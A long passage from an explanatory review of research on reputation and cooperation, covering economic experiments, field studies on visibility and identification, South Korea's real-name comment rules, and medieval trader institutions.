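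A short game may discourage cooperation whether or not players know when it will end, so fixed endings should also be compared with random ones in games of the same average length. In 2005, Pedro Dal Bó compared a game of exactly four rounds with one that continued after each round with probability 3/4, and so lasted four rounds on average. He also compared a game of exactly two rounds with one that had a continuation probability of 1/2. People cooperated more when the ending was random, as the theory predicts.

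### Small stakes and short lives

Most choices in these experiments cost the player no more than a pound or two at the time, whereas the roofer may have saved a month's income on the slates. Small stakes make it cheap to be generous, which could exaggerate cooperation, but they also make it easier to bear being refused help, which could understate how much people fear a bad reputation. These two errors need not cancel out. Many of the players were also first-year biology students, who had arrived with much the same standing and had no business or family to protect.

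In most of these games a reputation also lasted for only one session. Players in the Hamburg groups had to keep one pseudonym for all 20 rounds, and the screen showed everyone an accurate record of what they had done. These conditions are very favourable to reputation. The experiments give good evidence that people use a record when they are shown one, and that many behave worse once the record stops mattering. They do not test how long a bad name lasts when people forget and move away, or whether someone will give up a large gain today to keep customers ten years from now. Even Mao's month-long experiment does not test this, because the players met in a long series of short games.

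### Cooperating when nobody will know

Some people cooperate in the last round with a stranger they will never meet again. They cannot be protecting their standing with that partner, and in Hamburg even the experimenters could not tell which student made which choice, because students picked their own cables from a tangle and collected their pay from envelopes in a booth, one at a time. Some last-round cooperators may care about fairness or want to repay a partner who has cooperated so far. Others may have misunderstood the game or be carrying on from habit. Researchers cannot tell these motives apart from a last-round choice alone, although Stanca's one-off games suggest that repayment is one of them.

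Another possibility is that people never quite believe they are unobserved. If concern for reputation works automatically, a picture of eyes might be enough to trigger it. In a well-known 2006 study, Bateson, Nettle and Roberts put a picture of eyes in some weeks, and of flowers in others, above the price list in a university coffee room where people paid into an honesty box. People paid nearly three times as much for their drinks in the weeks with eyes. But the study covered only one coffee room over ten weeks, and the researchers could not tell who had paid.

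Later work has not supported an effect of that size on generosity. Northover and colleagues pooled the experiments in two meta-analyses in 2017 and found no overall increase in giving when people saw images of eyes. In a 2019 meta-analysis, Dear, Dutton and Fox found that antisocial behaviour such as littering and theft was less common near such images. Eyes may therefore discourage some rule-breaking, perhaps because people take them as a warning that somebody really is checking. The weak evidence for an effect on generosity removes one of the main reasons for thinking that last-round cooperators are only reacting to an imagined audience.

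## Field studies of visibility, identification and final terms

### Sign-up sheets and voting records

Air conditioners put a heavy load on California's electricity grid in hot weather. The utility Pacific Gas and Electric asks customers to accept a switch that lets it turn down their air conditioning remotely when demand peaks or a power plant fails. The programme is a real-life public goods game among neighbours, because everybody on the grid benefits from fewer blackouts while each volunteer puts up with a warmer home.

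In *Powering up with indirect reciprocity in a large-scale field experiment*, Yoeli, Hoffman and colleagues (2013) invited residents of 15 homeowners' associations to join by signing a sheet in a shared area, usually beside the mailboxes. Some sheets asked for a name and unit number, while others asked only for a code that hid who had signed. The sheets stayed up for three to ten days, and the residents did not know they were in an experiment.

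Among 1,408 residents who received letters describing the programme as a public good, 3.0% joined when the sign-up sheet hid their names and 8.8% joined when it showed them. Showing names had the largest effect where neighbours were likely to meet. It raised sign-ups from 4.8% to 11.4% in apartment buildings, but only from 2.4% to 3.8% in houses, which was not statistically significant. It also raised sign-ups from 2.4% to 9.9% among owners, but only from 4.5% to 5.9% among renters, who move more often and so have less reason to care what their neighbours think. The increase among renters was not significant either. Owners and renters differ in other ways, though the contrast between them grew stronger when the researchers adjusted for ethnicity, missed payments and past electricity use.

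A further 1,005 residents got letters that left out the public benefit. Of these, 6.1% joined when the sheets were anonymous and 8.6% when they were named. Yoeli and colleagues take the smaller gap as a sign that people fear disapproval only when they would be letting others down. But named sheets did about equally well with either letter, while anonymous sign-ups were half as common when the letter appealed to the public good. Concern for reputation does not obviously explain that drop. Residents who shared a sheet also all saw the same design, so the experiment contains far fewer independent comparisons than residents. The statistics allow for this, but the experiment covered only 15 associations.

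No one measured whether neighbours later treated the volunteers better. *Helping in humans and other animals*, a review, notes a general lack of real-world evidence that people reward those with good reputations. The sign-up sheets show that people care who sees them, but indirect reciprocity also requires that others reward them for their good reputation.

Gerber, Green and Larimer (2008), in *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout*, tested visibility on a much larger scale. They start from a standard account in which a citizen votes if

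pB + D > C.

Here p is the chance of casting the deciding vote, B is what the citizen gains if the better candidate wins, and C is the time and effort of voting. Since p is tiny in a large election, the decision to vote depends almost entirely on D, the value of doing one's duty. Gerber and colleagues split D into a private satisfaction and a social part that grows with the perceived chance that others will find out. They recognized that publicity might not help, because it could spoil the private satisfaction and because people sometimes defy a heavy-handed message. In earlier research, telling people "don't you dare litter" produced more littering than telling them nothing.

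The experiment covered 180,002 households in Michigan before the August 2006 primary election. The researchers left out households that would probably vote by post or in the Democratic primary, which had no important statewide contests. They randomly chose about 80,000 households to receive one of four mailings and sent the rest nothing. *Social Pressure and Voter Turnout in the United States*, a summary by the randomised-trials research centre J-PAL, reports that turnout was 29.7% without a mailing. A plain appeal to civic duty added 1.8 percentage points. A mailing that also said researchers were studying who voted added 2.5 points, and one that listed the household's own voting record added 4.9. The most effective mailing also listed the neighbours' records and promised an updated list after the election, and it added 8.1 points.

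Turnout records were already public in Michigan, so the mailings changed only how likely people thought it was that someone they knew would look at theirs. The last mailing also showed how often recipients' neighbours voted, which may have set an example as well as posed a threat. The effect of this mailing was still detectable two years later in the August 2008 primary, but not in that November's presidential election. Many recipients phoned to ask the senders to take them off the list.

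Rogers, Ternovski and Yoeli (2016) tested a milder hint of being observed in an experiment with 770,946 people. They added a line to letters encouraging people to vote, saying that someone might call afterwards to ask about the experience. The line increased turnout by more than a typical letter does on its own. The meta-analysis *Does observability affect prosociality?* finds that being observed has a small positive effect that varies with the circumstances. Most such schemes will probably have a smaller effect than the tripling in California.

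### Fingerprinting borrowers in Malawi

Unlike the neighbours in California and Michigan, who knew where to find each other, lenders in rural Malawi often could not be sure who was asking for a loan. Many people had no formal identity papers, so lenders accepted a passport, a health insurance number or even a letter from the village leader. A borrower who defaulted could reset their identity by applying again under another name. In *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012) tested what happens when a lender prevents this.

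The lender was the Malawi Rural Finance Corporation, a state-owned microfinance institution. It tried to refuse past defaulters and offer reliable borrowers larger loans at lower rates, but it relied on loan officers to recognise them. The median officer had worked for the lender for 13 years but at the current branch for only two. When an officer moved, most of what the lender knew about its borrowers went with that officer.

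The researchers randomly assigned 214 farmers' clubs, whose 3,206 members were applying for loans to grow paprika, to a fingerprinted group or a control group. Every club heard the same talk, which explained that defaulters would get no more loans and that good borrowers could get bigger ones. In the fingerprinted clubs, staff then scanned each member's prints and showed that a computer could identify a randomly chosen member from a thumbprint. The groups therefore differed in whether a defaulter could expect to escape the penalty. In the earlier pseudonym example, fingerprinting lowers r, the chance of escaping one's record, and leaves the rest of the game unchanged.

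The 1,147 farmers who borrowed received an average of $117 each as credit for seed, fertiliser and other supplies. Fingerprinting had no detectable effect on who was approved for a loan or who took one. It raised the average share repaid by the due date by about 7 percentage points, which was only weakly significant, and the share eventually repaid by 4 points, which was not significant.

The results behind these averages differed greatly between borrowers. Giné and colleagues used the control group to estimate how farmers' characteristics predicted repayment, gave every borrower a predicted repayment score, and divided the borrowers into fifths by score.

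| Predicted repayment | Average share repaid in the end, both groups | Estimated effect of fingerprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest fifth | 81% | +33 points |
| Second fifth | 81% | +6 points |
| Middle fifth | 93% | 0 points |
| Fourth fifth | 95% | −3 points |
| Highest fifth | 95% | −6 points |

The effect is statistically significant only in the lowest fifth. Without adjustment, the riskiest borrowers repaid 66.7% of their loans in the control group and 92.2% in the fingerprinted group.

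Part of the explanation is that the safer borrowers already repaid nearly everything, which left little to improve. The rest comes from what each kind of farmer can gain by defaulting, which Giné and colleagues model over two seasons. A farmer chooses a small or a large loan, then either uses the supplies on the paprika or diverts them, for instance by selling the fertiliser. The lender can collect only from the paprika, because the company that buys the crop pays the lender, which deducts the debt and credits the rest to the farmer's savings account.

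If defaulters can borrow again under another name, a farmer whose crop will probably fail does best by taking the large loan and diverting all of it. Once default means no loan next season, the same farmer does better by taking the small loan, which the crop can cover even in a bad year, and planting. A farmer whose crop is almost certain to succeed takes the large loan and invests it in either case, so fingerprinting doesn't change this farmer's behavior.

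The farmers' behaviour fits the model, though the evidence for each step is weaker than the evidence on repayment. In the riskiest fifth, fingerprinted borrowers took loans about $18 smaller and used about $45 more in bought supplies and labour on their paprika, against a group average of $51. Neither difference is statistically significant at the usual level, but the increase in spending on seed is. Fingerprinted farmers did not use less on their other crops, so the researchers think the control group had been selling or bartering the supplies.

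The method of dividing borrowers into fifths could itself have exaggerated the pattern. As David McKenzie explains in the World Bank's *Endogenous stratification*, when researchers fit a prediction to the control group and then use it to sort the same people, they mistake some control borrowers' bad luck for high risk. This inflates the apparent benefit for the people with the worst predictions and lowers it for those with the best, which may be why the table shows a loss in the top fifth. The problem can be substantial with samples of around 1,000, and the control group here had only 563 borrowers. Giné and colleagues checked for it by splitting the control group at random 1,000 times, predicting from one part and comparing with the other, and still found the effect on the riskiest borrowers. The effect is therefore probably concentrated among those borrowers, but the figure of 33 points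 is a rough estimate.

The "riskiest" label also depended heavily on where a farmer lived, so it doesn't necessarily mean "most dishonest". Farmers' personal characteristics explained only 5% of the variation in repayment within the control group, while adding the locality and the week of the club's first visit raised this to 46%. The main results were similar when the researchers predicted repayment from personal characteristics alone.

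Loan officers seemed not to know which clubs had given fingerprints and treated all clubs alike, so the borrowers were responding to what they expected the lender to do later. The study lasted one season, which was too short for borrowers to see the lender refuse a defaulter because of a fingerprint. They had good reason to take the threat of being refused seriously, because only 6.7% of the farmers had had any formal loan in the previous year and this lender was the largest source. Fingerprinting would be less effective where a defaulter could borrow from another lender that kept separate records. We also can't tell from the experiment how many people had been borrowing under false names, because the lender's managers had only anecdotes about that.

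### The last term and the last years of a career

Fingerprinting gives borrowers no added reason to repay if they never want another loan. Similarly, politicians in their last permitted term have no next election to win, even though everyone knows their names and records. In laboratory games, cooperation often breaks down near a known last round. Term limits let researchers look for the same pattern among people with decades in public life.

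Brazilian mayors can serve only two terms in a row. In 2003 the federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery, auditing how they had spent federal money and publishing the results. Ferraz and Finan (2011), in *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, used the audit reports to measure corruption. Mayors who could stand again misappropriated 27% less than mayors in their last term.

The government chose whom to audit by lottery, but which mayors were in their last term was not random. Second-term mayors have already won re-election, which may select for skilled politicians, and they have had four more years to learn where the money is. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, to account for selection, and with first-term mayors who had held political office before, to account for experience. The gap remained in both comparisons.

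Comparing mayors in their last term with first-term mayors who later won re-election may make the last term look worse than it is. In *Exposing Corrupt Politicians*, Ferraz and Finan found that voters punished corrupt mayors when the audits came out before the 2004 election, so the first-term mayors who won again may look clean partly because voters had removed corrupt ones.

The gap was also wider where people had less access to information and where courts were less likely to punish corruption. The result for courts makes sense because a mayor who might go to prison has something to lose even in a last term. The result for information is harder to explain by reputation alone, since voters can't punish what they don't know about. Perhaps local media also restrain mayors in their last term, through embarrassment or the attention of prosecutors, so that being unable to run again matters less.

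In *How Do Electoral Incentives Affect Legislator Behavior?*, Fouirnaies and Hall (2022) avoided much of the selection problem by following the same people over time. They studied about 6,000 members of American state legislatures with term limits. Once legislators could no longer stand again, they sponsored fewer bills, did less in committee and missed more votes, even though experience should, if anything, have made them more productive. But there was little evidence that they changed their ideological positions. People do less committee work when nobody will reward the effort, but they may keep voting in line with their beliefs without the prospect of an election because that takes no extra effort. Some of these legislators were presumably hoping for another office, so they still had a reason to protect their reputations in their last term.

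The evidence from business careers is more mixed. Dechow and Sloan (1991) found that chief executives of research-heavy companies spent less on research in their final years, which raises current profits but leaves the successor worse off. The cuts were smaller when executives owned more of the company's shares, which they can keep after leaving. Murphy and Zimmerman (1993) examined a wider set of changes around chief executives' departures and attributed most of those changes to earlier poor performance. Poor performance may lead a company both to cut its research budget and to lose its chief executive, even if the executive still cares about the company's future.

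## Anonymity and real-name rules as natural experiments

In Malawi, fingerprinting raised repayment most among the borrowers least likely to repay. Governments and website operators have hoped that requiring real names would similarly improve the behaviour of people who insult strangers online. Some have changed their rules on a known date, or applied them to some sites and not others, which lets researchers compare behaviour with and without real names. These are natural experiments, in which a government or company makes the change for its own reasons and nobody assigns people to groups at random.

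### Three explanations of online hostility

In 2004 the psychologist John Suler described the online disinhibition effect, in which people say things online that they would hold back in person. He lists anonymity as one cause, along with not seeing the other person's face and not having to deal with an immediate reaction. If he is right, the same people should write more politely once they have to give their names, but still less politely than they speak face to face, because the other causes remain.

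Postmes and Spears pooled earlier experiments in a 1998 meta-analysis and found instead that anonymous people tended to follow the norms of their group, not throw off norms in general. Newcomers to an anonymous forum whose regulars call politicians names will learn to do it too, while members of an equally anonymous forum for new parents may be kind. Requiring names should then reduce abuse where abuse is the custom, and could even make people less polite where politeness is.

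Bor and Petersen argued in 2022 that the internet mostly makes hostile people easier to see. According to Asia Economy's *Could Anonymous Users Cause Malicious Commenters?*, their eight studies of 8,434 participants found that people who are aggressive online are just as aggressive offline. Hostile people dominate discussions partly because everyone else gets bored and leaves. If Bor and Petersen are right, a real-name rule should change few people's behavior. It would reduce abuse if it drove hostile people away, but abuse could become a larger share of comments if milder people left first.

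### South Korea's identity checks

South Korea first required identity checks for comments on election-related sites. In July 2007 it extended them to large portals, news sites and video sites, after several cases in which anonymous posters had exposed and attacked private individuals. *Confirmation of unconstitutionality of Article 44-5, Paragraph 1, Sub-paragraph 2*, the Constitutional Court of Korea's unanimous ruling that ended the law in August 2012, sets out the history. The law covered 35 sites in 2007 and 153 in 2009, when the government lowered the threshold to 100,000 daily users.

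Before posting, users typically gave their name and resident registration number, the national identity number. The site had to keep this information until six months after the post came down, so that police or a victim could find the author. Readers still saw only a nickname. The law therefore did not change q, the chance in the earlier models that the next person knows someone's record, and mainly added the threat of legal action.

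*Empirical Analysis of Online Anonymity and User Behaviors* (Cho and Kim, 2012) examined about two million posts on a portal's political board, where people used nicknames, along with a newspaper forum that had always shown real names. It counted posts containing any of 34 swear words or 52 slanderous expressions, and compared the periods before and after the law with the same months of 2006.

On the nickname board, the share of posts with swear words fell from 5.2% in the 60 days before the law to 3.7% in the 60 days after. Over the same dates in 2006, it had risen from 6.0% to 6.7%. Slander also became less common. On the real-name forum, the share of posts with swear words stayed at 4.7%.

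Most of the improvement came from heavy users. People who posted more than 15 times a month wrote over three quarters of the posts, and the share of their posts containing swear words halved, from 2.1% to 1.0%. Among people who posted once a month, that share fell only from 19% to 16%.

Whether individuals reformed is much less clear. Cho and Kim also followed 199 people who had sworn on the board in the month before the law, and 32% of them swore again in the month after, compared with 30% of 378 people followed in the same way in 2006. Broken down by activity, this second analysis seems to reverse the first, with light users improving and heavy users getting worse, but it compares each 2007 group with the average for all the 2006 users. Heavy users have more chances than light users to swear in two consecutive months, with or without the law, so the breakdown is weak evidence of who responded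 to it.

The mix of people posting may have changed instead. Of the people who used the nickname board in the month before the law, 31% posted again in the month after, compared with 37% in 2006. On the real-name forum, the equivalent figure was higher than in 2006. Cho and Kim found no lasting fall in participation, but 2007 was a presidential election year and posts on the nickname board more than doubled over six months, so many people could have left without total participation falling.

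The law also changed less than it sounds. Most large Korean sites already checked identity at sign-up, as Cho and Kim mention in a footnote, and existing members had nothing new to do. The main change in July 2007 may have been the publicity about being traced.

*An empirical analysis of the effect of the real-name system on internet bulletin boards* (Woo, Nah and Choi, 2010) studied another well-known portal, though Cho and Kim point out that its sample was small and covered only the ten days before and the ten days after the law took effect. The numbers of posts, replies and IP addresses people posted from all fell, and users deleted more of what they wrote. Slander and swearing declined in replies to posts that were already abusive, but not in original posts or other replies. People still started quarrels, but fewer joined in, which is roughly what Postmes and Spears would predict if the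 law weakened the influence of a hostile custom. Neither of the other explanations predicts this pattern as well.

### Where the 0.9% comes from

Under Korea's real-name law, malicious comments fell from 13.9% of forum messages in 2007 to 13.0% in 2008, according to a January 2012 Korea IT Times report cited in Global Voices' *South Korea* (2012). The fall of 0.9 percentage points is small, but it cut the share of malicious comments by about 6%. Opponents of real-name rules often say that the law reduced malicious comments by only 0.9%, which understates the reduction about sevenfold. Poynter (2012) repeated this later version from the technology site TechCrunch, which credited the Korea Communications Commission, the regulator that enforced the law.

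The baseline is doubtful as well. *2008년 제한적본인확인제 적용대상사업자 선정* (2008), in the government newsletter 정보보호뉴스, mentions one study of the law's effects in September 2007 and another planned for May 2008. If the 13.9% came from the September study, the law was already two months old by then, and the comparison would miss any immediate effect. TechCrunch also reported that the government dropped the policy shortly after the study, but the government extended it to many more sites in 2009.

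The Constitutional Court relied on research that the regulator had submitted, and found no evidence in it of a significant fall in defamation and insults. This was enough for the court's purpose, because a government that restricts speech has to show a benefit, but it doesn't establish that there was no effect.

### The 2012 election

By the general election of April 2012, the regulator had announced that the law would end, and some news sites had stopped checking identities. In *The impacts of identity verification and disclosure of social cues on flaming*, Cho and Kwon (2015) used this difference between sites to compare 13,219 political comments by 5,753 people on 26 sites over the two-week campaign. Software marked a comment as flaming if it contained any of 651 listed swear words and insults.

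All the sites also let people sign in through a social media account such as Facebook or Twitter. This put the user's profile picture next to the comment and linked it to their page. The table gives the share of comments that contained flaming.

| Comments written in the two weeks | Site checked identity | Site did not | Signed in with social media | Signed in another way |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | 15.4% | 12.6% | 13.0% | 13.1% |
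| 4–9 | 20.4% | 14.8% | 13.5% | 20.7% |
| 10 or more | 18.5% | 7.2% | 5.6% | 17.2% |
| All | 18.1% | 11.5% | 10.7% | 17.0% |

Flaming was more common on the sites that checked identity, especially among heavy commenters. After matching commenters on how much they wrote and how they signed in, Cho and Kwon still found a significant difference in all three groups of commenters. For social media accounts, the matched difference was significant only among moderate commenters and fell just short of significance among heavy commenters.

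Cho and Kwon's study gives some reason to doubt that a name kept in the site's files has a large benefit, but it is too weak to show that identity checks cause abuse. Only five of the 26 sites still had the checks, and Cho and Kwon had to assume that chance determined which ones. A newspaper might instead have kept them because its readers were more abusive. On those five sites, 71 heavy commenters wrote nearly half of all the comments, so a few bad-tempered people could change the results substantially. People also chose how to sign in, and someone planning to be abusive would probably avoid an account that showed their face.

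### Names that readers can see

When a name is displayed, friends and colleagues can react to a post, not just the police. Cho and Kwon's social media result suggests that this restrains some people. The evidence from the real-name forum in Cho and Kim's data is mixed. Before the law, 36% of posts there by people who posted once a month contained slander, compared with 53% on the nickname board, but 22% contained swear words, compared with 19% on the nickname board. The two sites drew different readers, so neither gap isolates the effect of a displayed name.

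Rost, Stahel and Frey reported in 2016 that named commenters could be more aggressive than anonymous ones. They analysed more than 500,000 comments on a German petition website, where people could choose whether to show their names. They argue that many people who attack a politician or a company online believe they are right to do so because they are enforcing a norm, and that showing their names gives the attack more weight and earns them credit with those who agree. These commenters still care about their reputation, but with an audience that rewards anger.

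Since the users chose whether to show their names, the most committed may simply have been the most willing to do so. The study doesn't show what would happen if a site forced everyone to show their names, but it is good evidence against assuming that people will hold back when their names are visible.

### Lasting handles and visible histories

A site can also make people keep one nickname without telling readers who they are. Moore and colleagues (2021) studied this on the Huffington Post. At first, users could easily open new accounts. From late 2013 they had to verify an account through Facebook but could still comment under a nickname, and from mid-2014 their comments appeared under their Facebook names. Moore and colleagues measured the cognitive complexity of comments, using words that signal reasons, distinctions and qualifications. Scores were highest in the middle period, when users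 had lasting nicknames, and fell somewhat when real names replaced them.

This is the most direct comparison of stable pseudonyms with real names, but it comes from one site, and the last change also moved the discussion to Facebook's comment system. Elaborateness is also an imperfect measure of quality, since an elaborate comment can be nasty. Still, the third period was not the best of the three, as it should have been if legal names were what mattered.

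In March 2020, Naver, South Korea's leading portal, began letting readers see a commenter's past comments without revealing who the commenter was. Kim, Han and Jiang (2022), in *The impact of comment history disclosure on online comment posting behaviors*, studied the change with a regression-discontinuity design, which tests for a sudden jump at the moment a policy starts. A slow trend can't produce such a jump, though another change in the same few days could. Malicious comments, comments that users later deleted themselves, and the total number of comments all fell. Kim and colleagues count the fall in total comments as a side effect. The response was stronger among older women.

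*Effects of Comment History Disclosure on Portal News Comments* (Lee and Bang, 2021) compared Naver, which had made users' comment histories public, with Daum, a rival portal. Comments on Naver became longer and more positive, but their quality did not improve. Knowing that strangers could read two years of their comments apparently led people to take more care over their tone but not their arguments.

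Naver's own figures are more favorable. Bu reports in *Negative Comments Violating Naver Regulations Decreased by 63%* that Naver deleted 63.3% fewer rule-breaking comments in June 2020 than at the start of the year, while total comments were only 0.7% lower. But Naver had also let users block individual commenters in April and upgraded its automatic filter in June. Still, the near-normal total suggests that the drop in ordinary comments may have been temporary.

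### Who pays for a real-name rule

Requiring people to give their names makes it riskier to post a complaint about the mayor as well as an insult. The Constitutional Court thought that users who weren't sure what the law prohibited would often not post at all. The court valued anonymous speech particularly because it lets people without social or political power criticise those who have it. Foreigners, and Koreans abroad without a registration number, could not post because they could not pass the usual identity check.

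Popular pundits and critics of the government moved to foreign services such as Twitter, according to *SKorean court ends law requiring real names online* (Lee, 2012), an Associated Press report. Google had already refused to check users' identities on YouTube in 2009. It switched off uploads and comments for users in South Korea, who got them back by changing their country setting. Storing identities also created a risk of leaks. Global Voices describes a leak at SK Communications that exposed the personal information of over 35 million people, more than half the population.

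The argument continued after the ruling. In October 2019, after a celebrity's death that many people blamed on malicious comments, 69.5% of Koreans in one poll favoured real names for comments and 24% opposed them. Son and Jeong (2019) set out the two sides in a pair of essays, *인터넷 실명제*. Jeong, a law professor, argues that a name requirement punishes nobody, that anyone with something lawful to say can say it under their own name, and that discouraging abuse is kinder than prosecuting it afterwards. Son, a lawyer for the campaign group Open Net, replies that whistleblowers and sexual minorities need anonymity to escape retaliation.

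Son's argument is stronger, because Jeong considers only punishment by the courts. An employer can sack a whistleblower, and a family can throw out a gay teenager, over legal comments. Researchers would find it hard to measure how many people kept quiet for such reasons. The Korean studies count posts and participants, and the absence of a dozen whistleblowers would not noticeably change either count.

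The Constitutional Court of Korea has since distinguished between kinds of site. In *Case on Real-Name Verification on Internet During Periods of Election Campaigns* (2021), it struck down the identity checks that news sites had to make during campaigns. The following year, it upheld identity checks on public institutions' message boards by five votes to four (Choi, *Constitutional Court Rules 5:4 Constitutional Validity of Real-Name System*).

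### The legal name, the handle or the history

A lasting handle makes it harder to escape a bad record (r in the earlier models), and a visible history makes the next reader more likely to know about it (q). Neither effect requires readers to know anyone's legal name. A legal name also exposes the person to penalties from outside the forum, imposed by people who may be punishing the wrong thing.

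Verified pseudonymity is designed to keep the first two without the third. An outside service confirms that each nickname belongs to a single real person without telling the site who that person is, as with the once-only names that Friedman and Resnick preferred. Users who behave well also gain privileges, such as access to the busiest channels, that they can't sell or move to a new account. The identity checks would still put off some newcomers and can't be expected to make people agree about politics. So far the case for the design rests on a simplified economic model, not a trial.

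On present evidence, lasting handles and visible histories probably account for most of the improvement in online comments. The Korean law tied every comment to a legal name, with uncertain results. The Huffington Post got its best results with lasting nicknames, and Naver reduced malicious comments by showing users' past comments. But sites may still need a legal name on file, or at least a check on who is signing up, to stop people from replacing their handles. Son notes that the main Korean portals were still indirectly verifying new members in 2019. Naver's experiment therefore attached histories to accounts that were already fairly hard to replace, and the same histories might achieve little on a site where anyone can open a new account in a minute.

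## From community memory to formal records

Naver's comment histories covered only what people had written under news stories, but people in a village talk about nearly everything their neighbours do. Anthropologists coded 319 ethnographic documents from 153 cultures for evidence of 20 kinds of reputation. Four kinds appeared in more than half of the cultures: reputations for keeping to the group's customs, for acting in the group's interest, for social status, and for knowledge or skill. Reputations for honesty were fairly rare, and those for working with others towards a shared goal appeared in only 23% of cultures. Someone who pays every debt but skips the ceremonies may therefore still have a bad reputation.

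These figures describe what ethnographers wrote down, and most ethnographers have been men. About 56% of the evidence concerned only men, and 11% concerned only women. *Four Puzzles of Reputation-Based Cooperation* notes that women's reputations seem to matter more in matrilineal societies, and that a reputation for generosity brings benefits in a wide range of places.

Gossip becomes less reliable as groups grow. A village of 100 adults contains 4,950 pairs of people who could deal with each other, while a town of 10,000 contains about 50 million. Nobody can keep track of more than a small fraction of those pairs. In Nowak and Sigmund's simulations, cooperation had mostly collapsed in groups of only 100. Travel weakens gossip further, because a merchant can cheat in one port and never return. Traders and lenders tried several substitutes, each of which spread news further than gossip but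 usually with less information about the person.

### The Maghribi traders' letters

In the eleventh century, the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants with roots in North Africa, did business across the Muslim Mediterranean. A merchant in Fustat, now part of Cairo, might ship pepper to an agent in Sicily, who sold it and sent back the proceeds. The agent could report a lower price than he had received and keep the difference, and the merchant had no direct way to check.

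In *The Maghribi traders*, Greif (2012) argues that agents stayed honest mainly because other merchants in the group would hear about any cheating and stop employing them. The evidence survives because a synagogue in Fustat stored old papers that might mention God. One published collection has 818 documents, mostly letters, by or about known traders. About 15% of the letters' content concerns how other traders behaved.

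One of these letters is from Abūn ben Sadaqa, a Jerusalem trader accused of embezzling a Maghribi elder's money. He complained that nobody had been repudiated as much as he had, and that a former associate was ashamed to receive his letters. Letters could spread such an accusation across the Mediterranean. According to the historian Jessica Goldberg, whose work Greif cites, Abūn eventually cleared his name but had little success in keeping or extending his network.

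Greif also explains why merchants would refuse to hire an agent who had cheated someone else. Suppose, for illustration, that an agent could steal 100 dinars and that the job pays him 30 dinars a year more than he could earn elsewhere. An agent with a good reputation expects five more years of such work, with this merchant or another, so stealing would cost him 150 dinars. A known cheat expects only the two years that this job will last, because no other merchant will hire him. Stealing would cost him only 60 dinars, so to keep him honest the merchant would have to pay him over 50 dinars a year more than he could earn elsewhere. Hiring an agent with a good reputation is cheaper, so merchants need no further threat to join the boycott, provided each expects the others to shun the cheat too.

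In *Contract Enforcement, Institutions, and Social Capital* (2012), Edwards and Ogilvie rejected this account. They argued that none of Greif's examples showed that a coalition of traders had existed, and that the Maghribis used the courts to enforce agreements with agents. They accepted that some traders formed a web of trusted associates, which helped enforce agreements informally.

Much of the dispute concerns the reading of a few letters. Edwards and Ogilvie took Abūn's reference to a "court" as evidence of legal proceedings. Greif replied that the original word, *majlis*, can mean any place where people gather, and that a law court would normally have been called a *beit-din*. He also counted only four disputes over agents in Jewish courts, and none in Muslim courts, in all the secondary sources Edwards and Ogilvie cited. He had never claimed that the Maghribis avoided courts, and he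 thought courts helped by making misconduct public.

Greif's comparison with Genoa gives his case some support beyond these letters. At most 1.8% of the Maghribis' known agents and partners were Muslims, although Jews and Muslims dealt with each other readily in other kinds of business. In Genoa, outsiders handled at least 18.3% of the value that merchants sent abroad through agents between 1155 and 1164. An outsider has less to lose from a bad reputation within the group, so a group that relies on reputation should prefer its own members. But shared language and family ties could produce the same preference.

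The letters show fairly clearly that accusations spread and that the accused lost business. They cannot show how much honesty was due to reputation and how much to the courts, because traders did not deposit their papers systematically and may have sued one another in cases that left no record in Fustat. Greif writes in *Debate Regarding the Magrhibi Traders* that Edwards and Ogilvie first called the legal system the main means of enforcement, but by 2012 thought the evidence too thin to say whether the courts or reputation mattered more.

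### A judge's list of unpaid judgments

Letters work within a group whose members know whom to ask. *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade* (Milgrom, North and Weingast, 1990) models how strangers might trade with much less information. The "law merchant", the commercial rules and courts of medieval Europe, inspired the model, as did the fairs of Champagne, where merchants from Flanders and Italy traded cloth and spices.

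In their model, no two traders ever meet twice, and nobody knows what a partner did before. Without some institution, everyone cheats. Milgrom and colleagues add a judge who keeps records but has no power to collect money. Each deal then goes through these steps:

1. Each trader may pay a fee, Q, to ask the judge whether the other has an unpaid judgment.
2. They trade, honestly or otherwise.
3. A trader who has been cheated may complain, at a cost C, but only if he paid for the inquiry beforehand.
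4. If the complaint is valid, the judge awards damages, which the cheat can pay or refuse to pay.
5. The judge permanently records any refusal, and nobody trades honestly with that person again.

The rule in step 3 gives each trader a selfish reason to make inquiries. Without it, traders might save the fee and leave others to check for cheats.

Take the payoffs of the earlier prisoner's dilemma, less one point each, so that honest trade earns each side 1 point and cheating an honest partner earns 2. Let Q and C both be 0.5, and suppose that half of any payment is lost on the way, perhaps because the cheat has to sell land cheaply to raise it. Damages that cost the cheat 1 point then cancel what he gained by cheating, and the victim receives 0.5, just enough to make complaining worthwhile. The cheat will pay if his future trade is worth at least as much as the damages:

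(1 − Q) × δ/(1 − δ) ≥ 1, which gives δ ≥ 2/3 when Q is 0.5.

If everyone learned about everyone else's conduct for free, δ ≥ 1/2 would be enough to sustain honest trade. The judge's list works with far less information but requires more frequent trade. Traders also lose half their profits to inquiry fees, though nobody cheats or complains in equilibrium. In a harsher example from the paper, cheating is seven times as profitable as honest trade and inquiry fees take a third of the profits, yet the system still holds if δ is at least 0.9.

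This record lists only traders who refuse to make amends, so one who cheats and then pays keeps a clean name. The roofer who redid the widow's roof would have no entry. This encourages traders to make amends, but it hides a habit of cheating from the next customer. The judge might also threaten to blacken the names of honest traders who refuse to pay a bribe. Milgrom and colleagues show that the system can survive some such threats, because the judge's own business depends on a reputation for honesty.

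The model does not describe the historical fairs well. Edwards and Ogilvie (2011), in *What lessons for economic development can we draw from the Champagne fairs?*, found no private judges there. The counts of Champagne ran four tiers of courts, and towns and the church offered others. By the 1170s the counts were also appointing fair-wardens, who later witnessed contracts under an official seal and by the 1260s could confiscate goods and imprison debtors. Milgrom and colleagues had allowed that a local lord might appoint the judges, but they mainly asked how judgments could work without a state to enforce them. At the fairs, the state could enforce judgments against a debtor who stayed in Champagne.

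Exclusion mattered more when the debtor had gone home. The wardens would write to the authorities there and ask them to seize his goods or send him back. If letters failed, this could lead to reprisals against other merchants from the same place. In 1242–3, after some Piacenzans robbed Italian merchants on their way to the fairs, the count threatened to ban every merchant from Piacenza unless the victims got compensation. A town could not disappear as easily as one of its merchants, so the count put pressure on the whole town, including many people who had done nothing wrong.

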